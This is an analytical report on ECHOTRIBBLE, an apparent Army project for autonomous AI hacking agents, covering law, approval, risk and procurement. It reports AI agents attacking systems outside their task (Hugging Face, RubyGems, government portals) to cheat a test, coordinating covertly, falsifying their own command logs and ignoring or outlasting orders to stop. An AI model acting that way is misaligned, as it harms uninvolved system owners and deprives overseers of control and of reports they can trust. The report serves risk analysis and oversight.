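Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the best-known American policy on autonomous weapons, probably does not cover ECHOTRIBBLE. The directive requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and that senior officials review many such weapons before development and again before use. Both the original 2012 version and the January 2023 version exclude autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. Biddle calls ECHOTRIBBLE a platform for turning AI agents into autonomous weapons, which is a fair description in ordinary English, but the directive's reviews would not apply to it under the 2023 text.

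The definitions were still in dispute in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they needed an update. Any amendment since then could change whether the exclusion covers ECHOTRIBBLE, so anyone relying on it would need to check the applicability section of the current directive.

The software is still subject to legal limits even though the directive excludes it. Defense Department policy requires lawyers to review weapons the department intends to acquire, including those that use cyber capabilities. The department's *Law of War Manual* notes that not every cyber capability is a weapon, and it defers to each service's regulations on which ones need a review. The Army's rules are in Army Regulation 27-53, which it revised in 2019. Software meant to disable an adversary's systems completely is a strong candidate for review.

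A central question in such a review is whether forces can direct the weapon at a military target or whether it is indiscriminate by nature. That question would be harder to answer for ECHOTRIBBLE than for a conventional weapon. A review of one set of modules might not cover another set, and lawyers cannot examine code that an AI model will write during a mission. They could approve the software on conditions, such as a fixed list of modules or a ban on copying itself beyond a named network. Those conditions would serve some of the purposes that Directive 3000.09 serves for physical weapons.

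Approval to use a tool is separate from approval to buy it. ARCYBER cannot decide alone to attack a foreign network, because that authority comes from the president. Since 2018, a classified order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, has allowed the president to delegate defined parts of that authority to the defense secretary for urgent operations. The secretary acts through US Cyber Command. Because the order is classified, outsiders cannot tell how far down the chain of command the power to approve a mission now extends, or whether the White House changed the terms in 2026.

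Congress has a smaller role. Federal law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 48 hours after the military uses an approved cyber capability as a weapon. Every quarter, the secretary must also send them the results of legal reviews of such weapons. The committees could therefore learn of a review of ECHOTRIBBLE well before the public, but these notices don't let them veto a particular mission.

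The approval system is another reason to favor the narrow reading of "predefined triggers". An official who authorizes an attack normally needs to know what it will hit and what effect it will have. Software that could add its own targets would leave the official approving an open-ended category. With triggers that set firm limits, the official could approve a named network, a list of permitted effects and an end date, and operators could put the same limits into the software. Novotny described something similar when he told Axios that a team training a model to hack a country would know beforehand about that country's hospitals and schools.

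Policy in 2026 was moving toward more offensive operations. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September, in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, that officials had previewed a strategy emphasizing offense, AI adoption and closer ties with industry. A strategy sets priorities and would not by itself change who approves an attack.

### Gaps in policy and staffing

The general rules on weapons and operations were written with human operators in mind, and specific rules for agents were missing at the start of 2026. A Congressional Research Service briefing that February quoted a Defense Department information center as finding "no known official government guidance or policies yet specifically on agentic AI". Novotny answers this kind of concern by arguing that existing military rules already govern the risks. That is reasonable for choosing targets, since the law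 protecting a hospital is the same whether a person or an agent attacks it. It is less convincing for questions that rarely arise with human operators, such as how often an agent must check in or what evidence of reliability it needs before it may act alone.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee's tasks include developing a policy for evaluating, governing and reducing the risks of AI systems more advanced than any that exist. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, about ten weeks after the June slides' date for an ECHOTRIBBLE prototype. On that schedule, the supplier would make its main design choices before the committee reported. The Army could still apply a new policy before using the tool, but changes would cost more by then.

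The department may also be short of people to put such policies into practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, released a report on the Pentagon's responsible-AI program on 14 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the office of the Pentagon's AI chief told the auditors that its responsible-AI team, which serves the whole department, had filled 3 of 10 positions. ARCYBER has its own lawyers and governance board, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon team would review ECHOTRIBBLE. But the vacancies suggest that ARCYBER could expect little help from that team in writing detailed rules for agents.

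ARCYBER could clear up much of the uncertainty by describing the limits it intends to place on the software. Bot Mutiny notes that the command left questions unanswered, including what it would do to prevent inadvertent damage.

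## How such software could cause unintended damage

The main risks of software built to ECHOTRIBBLE's description are that it could hit the wrong target, damage other systems on the way, spread beyond the target network, keep running when it should stop, or fall into an adversary's hands. There is no public evidence that any of this has happened with ECHOTRIBBLE. The concerns are based on warnings three experts gave The Intercept, incidents with other AI agents in 2026, and two earlier worms, Stuxnet and NotPetya, that spread far beyond their apparent targets.

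### What AI agents did in 2026

The Intercept compared the project with four incidents in which AI agents broke into, or tried to break into, systems they had not been told to attack. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, The Intercept wrote that the agents had no commands to attack anything. That is true of three of the incidents. In the fourth, at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the agents had orders to hack other targets.

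The fullest independent account of the Hugging Face attack is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a given program using a given flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them, so that they could cheat. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the exercises were impossible to solve in the permitted way, which gave many agents a reason to look for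 another.

The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their task. They also expected a checker to read their logs during scoring, but OpenAI ran no such check, and they could have passed with answers they had already worked out. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to read more than a thousand very long logs and warn that those tools made errors, so some details may be wrong, but the finding that many agents took part is well supported.

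The other three incidents began with ordinary research tasks:

- **Australia.** An OpenAI agent on a health research task, as Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) describes it, entered a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance program. It reached public and non-public files, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that, so far, officials did not believe it had reached personal information (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026)). The access was on 18 June, and OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days later, by the dates in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*.
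- **RubyGems.** On 11 May, agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to this public library of code for the Ruby programming language. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, concluded that internal OpenAI agents were responsible. They worked from the packages alone, without the agents' reasoning, so this is an inference. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for a time, and OpenAI was investigating the report in mid-September, according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*.
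- **US Education Department.** On 17 June, agents looking for school statistics sent more than 200,000 requests to a department website and made a basic attempt to hack it. The research lab Transluce found no sign that they succeeded, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). Transluce does not confidently attribute the attempt to OpenAI, although DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, does.

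These three are fairly weak evidence about software with an assigned target. They show that an agent may break into a system because that looks like a quick way to finish an ordinary job. The Army would send its agents to break in, so the danger in that case is that they attack the wrong systems or too many.

The Hugging Face incident is better evidence, because those agents had assigned targets and a rule about how to attack them. Neither the targets nor the rule kept them on task once the permitted route seemed closed. A military mission could also prove impossible, for example if the owner had moved the target to another network. The comparison is still imperfect, because about 95 percent of the agents used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and they were trying to fool a test. An agent on a real mission would have less reason to do that, unless its training had rewarded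 it for reporting success.

Investigators have linked all four incidents, with varying confidence, to a single company's agents. Nobody has published how many similar runs caused no trouble, so the incidents show that such failures happen but not how often.

### Hitting the wrong target

The software could mistake one machine for another, or it could identify a machine correctly and attack it without permission. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, warned of the second failure when he told The Intercept, "We've seen AI systems knowingly attack systems that were not intended targets." He also called it "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous AI a mandate to neutralize threats. Biddle notes that Krueger founded Evitable, which campaigns for a moratorium on AI development. Krueger's position on AI is therefore public, but the Hugging Face logs support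 his statement that AI systems have knowingly attacked unintended targets.

Krueger added that AI systems in simulations had been willing to kill to achieve their goals. These simulations are weaker evidence, since a model may act differently if it recognizes that a scenario is invented.

A more exact description of the target would reduce mistaken identity but do little to stop an agent from exceeding the limits it was given. Predefined triggers would help with both problems only if ordinary code enforced them and the AI model could not change that code.

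If the software hit the wrong system, the clearest sign would be that the intended target kept working while another system failed. ARCYBER might notice that the target was still working but miss the other failure, especially if the damaged system's owner kept quiet. The agent's own report would not settle which system it had hit. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the agents whose logs they examined had falsified part of the record of their own commands. The falsifications they found were small experiments, but because agents can falsify their records, ARCYBER would need a separate source of information about the target.

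### Damaging a system on the way

Hyrum Anderson runs the AI security company Abundant and previously worked in cybersecurity at Microsoft and for the US government. He accepted that the software might well hit its target, but asked, "Will it go through a US water utility on its way"? An adversary might have set up its command and control there, he said, and the software might take down the utility as well.

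Such software could damage bystanders' equipment because state hackers often work through other people's devices. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had disrupted a network of hundreds of hijacked routers, mostly in American homes and small offices, which Chinese state hackers had used to hide their activity. The FBI had a court's permission and had first tested its method on the relevant router models. A software agent that came across such a router during a mission might have neither legal permission nor a tested method.

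A mistake would be especially bad at a water utility. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) describes widespread weaknesses and argues that smaller utilities need hands-on help. Software could also cause damage while only looking for its target, because even a routine network scan can make industrial equipment fail. In its guide to securing such equipment, the US standards agency NIST describes a scan that froze a control system at a chip factory and ruined wafers worth $50,000.

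The 2026 incidents support Anderson more directly than the other warnings. Before attacking Hugging Face, the agents took over computing space that a customer rented from the cloud company Modal, and they used it as a base. Earlier, on 4 July, agents at OpenAI had overloaded an internal software store, causing it to fail. According to Willison's (2026) blog post on the findings, many of the RubyGems packages were used to collect public documents from British government websites. RubyGems was mostly a means to that end, but its maintainers spent hours dealing with the attack.

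Unintended damage would first appear as an unexplained failure at an organization outside the conflict. Anderson pointed out that many small businesses, law firms and operators of critical infrastructure employ no cybersecurity professional. Without one, an organization might blame faulty hardware, and ARCYBER might never learn of the damage.

### Spreading past the target network

Stuxnet, discovered in June 2010, is the best-known case of a worm that spread beyond its target despite careful limits. Researchers and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. It was built to damage the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, and it interfered only with industrial controllers whose equipment matched a particular setup. A copy on a USB drive would infect no more than three computers, and the worm was programmed to stop spreading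 on 24 June 2012.

Stuxnet's limits on spreading did not keep it in Iran. By late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. Symantec traced about 12,000 of the infections to five organizations in Iran. The limit on what Stuxnet would damage worked much better. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and there are no confirmed reports of physical damage elsewhere. Owners of infected computers around the world still had to find and remove it.

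NotPetya had far fewer limits. The worm, which the US and British governments attribute to the Russian military, began spreading on 27 June 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, so its first victims were mainly organizations that did business in Ukraine. It then searched for new targets mostly inside the networks it had entered rather than across the open internet. But it did not check who owned a computer before making its data unusable, and it could spread through a multinational company's internal network to offices on other continents.

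Microsoft saw NotPetya infections in Ukraine and 64 other countries. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs and put its losses at up to $300 million. The American drugmaker Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. A White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The victims also included the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Because it is unclear whether the attackers wanted the worm to spread so far, NotPetya is better evidence of how much damage uncontained software can do than of how often containment fails by accident.

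By these counts, Stuxnet reached more countries than NotPetya but did far less damage outside its target, mainly because it checked the equipment it found before acting. For ECHOTRIBBLE, strictly limiting what the software may disable would probably prevent more harm than limiting where it may go, though the Army would want both limits.

An AI agent could make the first kind of limit harder to keep. Stuxnet's makers knew the plant's equipment and could write an exact check into a fixed program. If a model rewrites the software for each new device, each rewrite could remove or weaken that check. The June slides show one device producing three copies. If every copy then spread to three new devices, there would be 88,573 instances after ten rounds, close to Symantec's count for Stuxnet. Real networks would run out of suitable devices or block some copies, but the calculation shows why a limit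 on the number of rounds matters.

The escape of such software usually becomes apparent when outsiders find copies. A small security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet while investigating a client's computers in Iran that kept restarting. By then the worm had been spreading for about a year, so its makers could not have stopped the existing copies by fixing the original.

### Failing to stop

A mission can become pointless or harmful after it begins, for instance if a ceasefire takes effect. William Marcellino, a senior behavioral scientist at the research organization RAND, told The Intercept that current public AI lacks the deep world knowledge that lets a soldier see that an action is a bad idea. He warned that powerful machines without judgment might pursue a goal in unintended ways if their scaffolding was poor. Scaffolding is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools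 and can block some of its requests.

Marcellino is probably right that a soldier would handle many surprises better, but lack of knowledge seems to be only part of the problem. In the Hugging Face logs, the agents identified the attack as out of scope and even unethical, and they joined it anyway. A model with more knowledge of the world might therefore still do the wrong thing. Good scaffolding is more dependable because it can block an action regardless of why the model chose it.

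An order to stop may not work either. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes an AI agent that rapidly deleted the inbox of a safety researcher at Meta while she watched, and kept going when she asked it to stop. This is only one anecdote, and it involves an office tool.

The underlying behavior can be persistent, as OpenAI found. The company investigated after the outage on 4 July, and on 6 July it replaced the software store that agents had used for messages. This erased everything they had written there. New tests started the next day, and by 17:00 UTC on 8 July agents were communicating again through the replacement. The attack faded only after a large group of agents stopped at once on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. Some of the remaining agents assumed the loss of access was a temporary fault and decided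 to wait.

In both cases, the people who stopped the agents controlled the computers or the accounts. ARCYBER would have no such control over a copy running on an adversary's machine. An expiry date built into ordinary code would be more reliable than asking the model to stop, but it has to be early enough, and Stuxnet's came two years after the worm was discovered.

If the software failed to stop, it might break a system after the mission had officially ended. A surviving copy might also disable a target again each time its owner repaired it. The adversary could reasonably interpret either failure as a new attack, which would be especially dangerous during a ceasefire.

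### Being captured and reused

NotPetya also shows how an attacker can reuse someone else's hacking tool. It spread partly through a tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the leak, but many organizations had not installed it. The tool contributed to heavy losses at American companies, including Merck and FedEx.

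That tool leaked, whereas the targets of an ECHOTRIBBLE attack could capture any copy that failed to delete itself. Defenders can remove much of a conventional tool's value by fixing the flaws it uses. A captured agent could remain useful for longer if it could find new flaws. An adversary's gain would depend on how much more capable the agent was than AI models that anyone can download.

An adversary might also turn the software against its owner without copying it. CNAS warns that enemies could manipulate military AI through malicious inputs or hidden backdoors. An agent inside a hostile network has to read material that its opponent controls. Army officials have the same worry about their own defensive agents. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," Wayne Sok, an Army product manager, said in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token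 costs*. The research agenda *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), on a website of the US Military Academy at West Point, also warns that such agents make malicious misuse easier.

If someone captured the tool, there might be no sign of it until someone used the tool again. Investigators would then find code they recognized in an attack on a third party, and the Army might be blamed for an operation it had not ordered.

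### How a small risk adds up

A small risk per mission can become large over a campaign. ECHOTRIBBLE has no published failure rate, so the figures here are hypothetical.

Suppose each mission carried a 3 percent risk of a breach, meaning going outside the permitted area, and that missions did not affect one another. A breach would not always cause damage. Over 20 missions, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46 percent. It would pass 50 percent at the 23rd mission.

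Testers could try to measure this risk, but the rate on real missions could be higher than their result for several reasons:

- A mission could last much longer than a test scenario and offer more chances to stray.
- The software would have to use other people's credentials to do its job, so the line between permitted and forbidden ones would be less clear.
- Each copy could carry its own risk. With four instances per mission, as in the June slides, 20 missions would give 80 chances and a probability of about 91 percent.

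The risk on a real mission could also be lower than in testing. Testers might deliberately weaken the barriers around the software to see what it would do, and the Army could restore them for real missions. The supplier might leave fewer decisions to the model in the final version. The chance of at least one breach over many missions depends heavily on the risk per mission. Over 20 missions, a 1 percent risk per mission gives about an 18 percent chance of at least one breach, and a 10 percent risk gives about 88 percent.

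The most doubtful assumption is that the missions fail independently. If all 20 used the same model and ran into the same weakness, they would tend to fail together. In the extreme case, the chance of at least one breach would fall to 3 percent, but a breach on one mission would mean a breach on all 20. The Army might prefer scattered small failures to a simultaneous failure of every mission.

To keep the chance of any breach below 1 percent over 20 independent missions, the risk per mission could be no more than about one in 2,000. Testers would need about 6,000 runs without a breach to show that with 95 percent confidence.

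### What safeguards the documents mention

Only two features in the reported ECHOTRIBBLE text could limit unintended damage: the option to set predefined triggers and self-removal after the task. If self-removal worked on every device, it would leave fewer copies that could spread or be obtained by others, though the Army seems to have wanted it mainly for secrecy.

The Army asked for many more safeguards in Project Griffin, its program for defensive agents. According to DefenseScoop, the August 2026 solicitation required a complete audit trail of every action and a "master kill switch" that could stop pending higher-level actions within seconds. Administrators also had to be able to adjust the system's confidence threshold for taking action and undo commands agents had triggered.

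Some of these features would be hard to transfer. A kill switch needs a connection, and software cannot undo the deletion of data unless someone has kept a copy. A confidence threshold can be built into the software and needs neither a connection nor a copy. The Griffin solicitation came two months after the June ECHOTRIBBLE event and concerns networks that the Army controls, so it is weak evidence that ARCYBER considered the same features and left them out. It does show that an Army buyer could publish such requirements without revealing how a system works.

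Outside checks on the software may also be weaker than before. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk of civilian harm. It is unclear whether those cuts would affect a small software project, which the department's main testing office might never have overseen.

The Intercept asked ARCYBER how it would prevent the software from causing unintended damage, but the command did not respond. Military commands often decline to discuss offensive projects, so its silence is weak evidence that safeguards are missing. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept concluded that the risk would probably depend on whether the Army is able and willing to impose guardrails, and noted that AI companies have struggled to restrict their own agents.

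## How a supplier was chosen and whether a prototype exists

ArCTIC and CFIC chose one company's proposal on 8 October 2026, but there is no public evidence of a signed contract or a working prototype. Almost every date in the competition comes from Stanciuc's account of CFIC's website.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What it commits the Army to |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 43 people from 29 organizations meet in Augusta | Nothing |
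| June to October | Companies submit 65 white papers | Nothing beyond assessing them |
| 6 to 8 October | Five companies present their proposals online | Nothing beyond assessing them |
| 8 October | ArCTIC and CFIC pick one proposal | Working toward a contract, with no duty to sign one |
| 13 October | All the companies have learned their status | Nothing new |
| No date given | Statement of work and contract | Paying for the agreed work if the company delivers it |

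### From 65 white papers to one proposal

No outlet has reported how the assessors scored the proposals. The closest published guide is Army Contracting Command's *Automated, Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Enabled Help Desk* (2025), a notice for a competition that CFIC helped run for a different Army office. The competition sought a chatbot for users of a military cyber training platform, which has little in common with ECHOTRIBBLE, but it followed the same steps of a workshop, white papers, online presentations and a selection, so ARCYBER may have used similar rules.

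In the help desk competition, the Army wrote its request for proposals after the workshop and drew on the discussions there. If ARCYBER did the same, the June slides and event page were closer to a draft than to the requirements companies finally bid on. The laptop and iPad example might have changed by then. The October page that Antipov paraphrased is probably better evidence of what the companies were competing to build.

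The Intercept's question-and-answer document may have come from the process described in the notice. Companies interested in the help desk could submit written questions, and CFIC planned to email the answers. A document sent that way could reach dozens of companies without appearing on a public website.

The June attendance list is a poor guide to who competed. Besides Amazon Web Services, it included Dakota State University, the Army's C5ISR center (which researches communications and surveillance technology), and the Air Force's 305th Cyberspace Operations Squadron. The two military bodies presumably attended to advise or observe, not to bid. If no organization submitted more than one white paper, at least 36 of the 65 came from organizations that were not in Augusta. The chosen company could easily be one that did not attend.

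The assessors cut the field from 65 to five before the presentations. For the help desk, a white paper could be at most eight pages, and assessors gave it zero to five points on each of six criteria, including technical approach and "schedule and price". Each help desk finalist then had an hour to present and demonstrate its product. If ECHOTRIBBLE had similar limits, the team based its choice on at most eight pages and an hour-long video call for each finalist, and made it on the last day of the calls. That may be enough to decide which company to negotiate with, but it could not show that the software would work against active defenders. No outlet has reported whether any finalist had software to demonstrate.

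Selection does not guarantee a sale either. The help desk notice let the buyer purchase "all, some, and/or none" of the finalists' products and choose a company that met only some of the requirements. If ARCYBER used similar terms, its choice would be weak evidence that any company could supply everything on its list.

### Why Gizmodo described an earlier stage

Gizmodo's "whitepaper phase" subheading was already out of date when Pearl's article appeared late on 19 October, less than 12 hours before Stanciuc's. Pearl's article itself mentions the later assessment event and the five presentations. Both writers cite the same CFIC page. CFIC could have added the result to that page overnight, but the companies had known the result for six days, so Pearl more likely overlooked it.

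Gizmodo was wrong only about the stage of the competition. Pearl also wrote that it was "not at all clear" whether the Army had obtained any AI hacking tools from the project, and the selection does not change that. Calling ECHOTRIBBLE an existing weapon would be a bigger error, because in October the Army chose only a proposal.

### How a prototype can lead to production

CFIC describes the next step only as a "contract". Judging by the sister project, it will probably be an other transaction agreement. But the help desk buyer, which also planned to use such agreements, kept ordinary contracts and purchase orders as alternatives.

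These prototype agreements fall under section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code, which the help desk notice cites by its old number, 2371b. The law usually requires either a business that does little conventional defense contracting to play a significant role, or parties outside the federal government to pay at least a third of the cost. These conditions reveal little about ECHOTRIBBLE's supplier, because a startup could meet them and so could a large defense contractor with the right partner.

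The main attraction for a supplier is the chance to sell the Army the finished product without going through another competition. The Army can buy this way if it chose the company competitively and the company completed the prototype successfully. Army Contracting Command describes this route in its notice and says that it depends on available funds.

The prototype agreement must also provide for production. The Army gave the company REAN Cloud a production agreement, at first worth up to $950 million, for moving military software to the cloud. Oracle objected, and in 2018 the GAO, which rules on such disputes, agreed because the prototype agreement had not provided for production and the prototype work was unfinished.

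The October competition could therefore be the only one for ECHOTRIBBLE, and the chosen company might go from a short proposal to a production contract without facing a rival again. Much would then depend on the acceptance test, because a lenient one would let the Army buy many copies of a tool that had worked only on easy networks. The Army could also stop after the prototype, since a provision for production permits a production contract but does not require one.

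### The November delivery date

The June slides put delivery of the prototype at around 23 November 2026, about six months after the start of work. The selection came only 46 days before that date. But the schedule was already too short when ARCYBER presented it, because even a contract signed when the companies met in Augusta in June would have left only five months.

Someone probably drew up the schedule for an earlier start and never corrected it. The six months might instead have begun with work inside ArCTIC, which writes some of its own software, but there is no evidence of that.

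The first ECHOTRIBBLE presentations came 104 days after the June event, while the help desk schedule allowed 152 days between the same two steps. ARCYBER moved fairly quickly but still could not have met the date on its own slides, so a slow competition does not explain the gap.

The six-month estimate is more useful than the date. Work normally starts once a contract is signed, so a contract signed in mid-October would make the prototype due in mid-April 2027, and one signed on 31 December would make it due at the end of June. Both dates assume that six months is enough, but the buyer made that estimate before any company had proposed a design.

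Some form of prototype could still have arrived in November. The chosen company may already sell a C2 framework or an AI agent that it could adapt, and the help desk buyer was willing to consider off-the-shelf products. That buyer also asked for an "incremental" prototype, one delivered in stages. An early version of ECHOTRIBBLE that ran on one type of device could fairly count as a prototype even if it lacked most of what ARCYBER had asked for. A report of a delivery this winter would mean little unless it specified which functions worked.

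If delivery came as late as mid-April, the supplier would have about ten weeks to respond to any new policy from the AI Futures Steering Committee, whose report is due by the end of January.

### What has become public since 20 October

As of early December, there were no press reports of a contract, a named company or a finished prototype. The latest article found on the project is Antipov's, from 21 October, and its headline still describes ECHOTRIBBLE as something the Pentagon wants. The planned delivery date has since passed, apparently without an announcement. CFIC may have updated its October page, but the published accounts of it are from 20 and 21 October and would not show later changes.

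The press reported no questions from Congress either. That is only weak evidence that nobody asked, because members can raise a military hacking project in letters or closed briefings that reporters never see.

An official notice about ECHOTRIBBLE could exist without press coverage. The federal contracting site SAM.gov carried the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center's *Forensics and Malware Analysis Laboratory Assessment Event (AE)* (2025), which invited companies to compete for another ARCYBER project but did not name a winner. General web searches show no such notice for ECHOTRIBBLE, but their results can be months behind the site.

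The Pentagon usually withholds its entries in the public contract database for 90 days, so a contract signed on 15 October might not show up until mid-January 2027. A classified contract might never appear. The lack of a public record in early December is therefore weak evidence that the Army had not signed a contract.

Three important facts remain undisclosed:

- **The company.** CFIC has not named it, or the four finalists that lost.
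- **The value.** Bot Mutiny notes that The Intercept's report gives no figure. ARCYBER probably has one, since companies usually propose a price.
- **The underlying AI model.** The supplier might not have settled on one. It could also use several models, or replace one during development.

The supplier might be the first to announce a contract. *DOW Awards Sigma Defense OTA to Deliver Prototype of SUNet 2.0* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Sigma Defense had won an other transaction agreement for a prototype of a secure unclassified network, and the company's chief executive commented publicly on the award. But SUNet is a communications network, and the supplier of an offensive hacking tool has more reason to keep quiet. ARCYBER could also require silence in the contract.

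### What would show that a prototype had arrived

Public signs of progress would vary in strength:

- **A statement from ARCYBER that it had accepted a prototype** would be the best evidence. A statement that it had begun testing one would show that software existed but not that it met the requirements.
- **A production contract without a new competition** would be strong indirect evidence if the Army used the route in section 4022, because the law requires a successful prototype first.
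- **A payment to the supplier** would be weaker. Agreements of this kind often pay in stages, and an early payment might cover only a design or a test plan.
- **A contract notice or a company press release** would show that the Army had ordered a prototype, and perhaps when to expect it.
- **A line in the Army's next budget request** would show only that the Army wanted to continue.

Some of these records might not use the name ECHOTRIBBLE. A contract could refer to the "Agentic C2 Framework Tool", and the company could sell the software under its own brand name. Anyone looking for signs of delivery should also search for the official name and for new ARCYBER awards in Augusta.

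## What AI hacking systems could already do by late 2026

By December 2026, AI models had broken through a hardened test network without human help, and others had copied themselves onto computers they had hacked. No published test had shown the combination ARCYBER wanted, a single program that could do both, work offline and stay hidden from active defenders. Some of the best evidence appeared after ARCYBER made its request, and the successes known when companies met in Augusta on 24 June came from easier tests.

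### Moving through a network unaided

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published the most useful results. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack by itself. The table compares AISI's April results, from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, with its 1 December results, from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

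| | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
| Network | Small and weakly defended, with a planted route to the goal | Hardened, with no planted route |
| Best model | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Full successes | 3 of 10 attempts | 12 of 12 attempts |
| Starting point | Access to the network | No login details, but more internal access than AISI intended |
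| Defenders | None | Automated protection, but no security team |

The Last Ones range has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and averaged 22 steps across its attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

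Zero Energy was much harder. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. AISI told the models only to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows computers, not how to do it. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, but needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about five hours, which is the time some headlines gave.

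How the models worked is as relevant to ECHOTRIBBLE as their success rate. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its highest cyber risk level, if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. ARCYBER asked for a similar capability, but with added requirements on stealth, size and offline work.

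Even with 12 successes in 12 runs, the true failure rate on that network could be as high as about 22 percent at 95 percent confidence.

AISI misconfigured a router, which made the test easier by letting the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the models can enter a company from outside. The error matters less for ECHOTRIBBLE, because the example in the Army's slides also begins with the software on a laptop inside the network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

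AISI also switched off the safeguards that limit hacking help in the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra. An Army supplier would need a similarly unrestricted model. OpenAI offers a more permissive version to approved security users and monitors its use, but has not said publicly whether an offensive military project would qualify.

Other features of the test limit how far the result applies to real networks. Zero Energy was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the simulated company's own machines, so it did not cover the cloud systems on CFIC's list. Its software updates dated from before September 2026, and AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections that did not work well with the simulation. But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve it.

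It is unclear whether any model available in June could have solved Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. AISI has not yet published results on this range for other companies' models. The public evidence in June therefore supported the claim that an AI agent could sometimes cross a weak network, and by December it supported the claim that an agent could reliably cross a fairly strong network with no active defenders.

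### Adapting to different devices

AI models can work with several kinds of system, but no published test resembles the laptop example in the Army's slides. In Zero Energy, the models started from a Linux machine and took over Windows computers. The task required them to use both systems, but not to install themselves on either.

AISI's Cooling Tower range tests models on a less common kind of system, simulated industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That is progress, but a 30 percent success rate would be poor for a mission that may allow only one try.

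The security company Irregular tested models on real software and hardware instead of a simulation. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14 and 17 percent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. These results suggest that a model can often handle a product nobody prepared it for, but that it fails often enough that a supplier might prefer to build versions for common devices in advance.

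The iPad remains the least supported part of the Army's example. None of the published accounts of these tests mentions one.

### Copying itself

Ordinary worms have copied themselves since the 1980s, so self-copying requires nothing new if ECHOTRIBBLE's AI model stays on a server or plans the mission beforehand. It is much harder if each copy of the software has to include the model.

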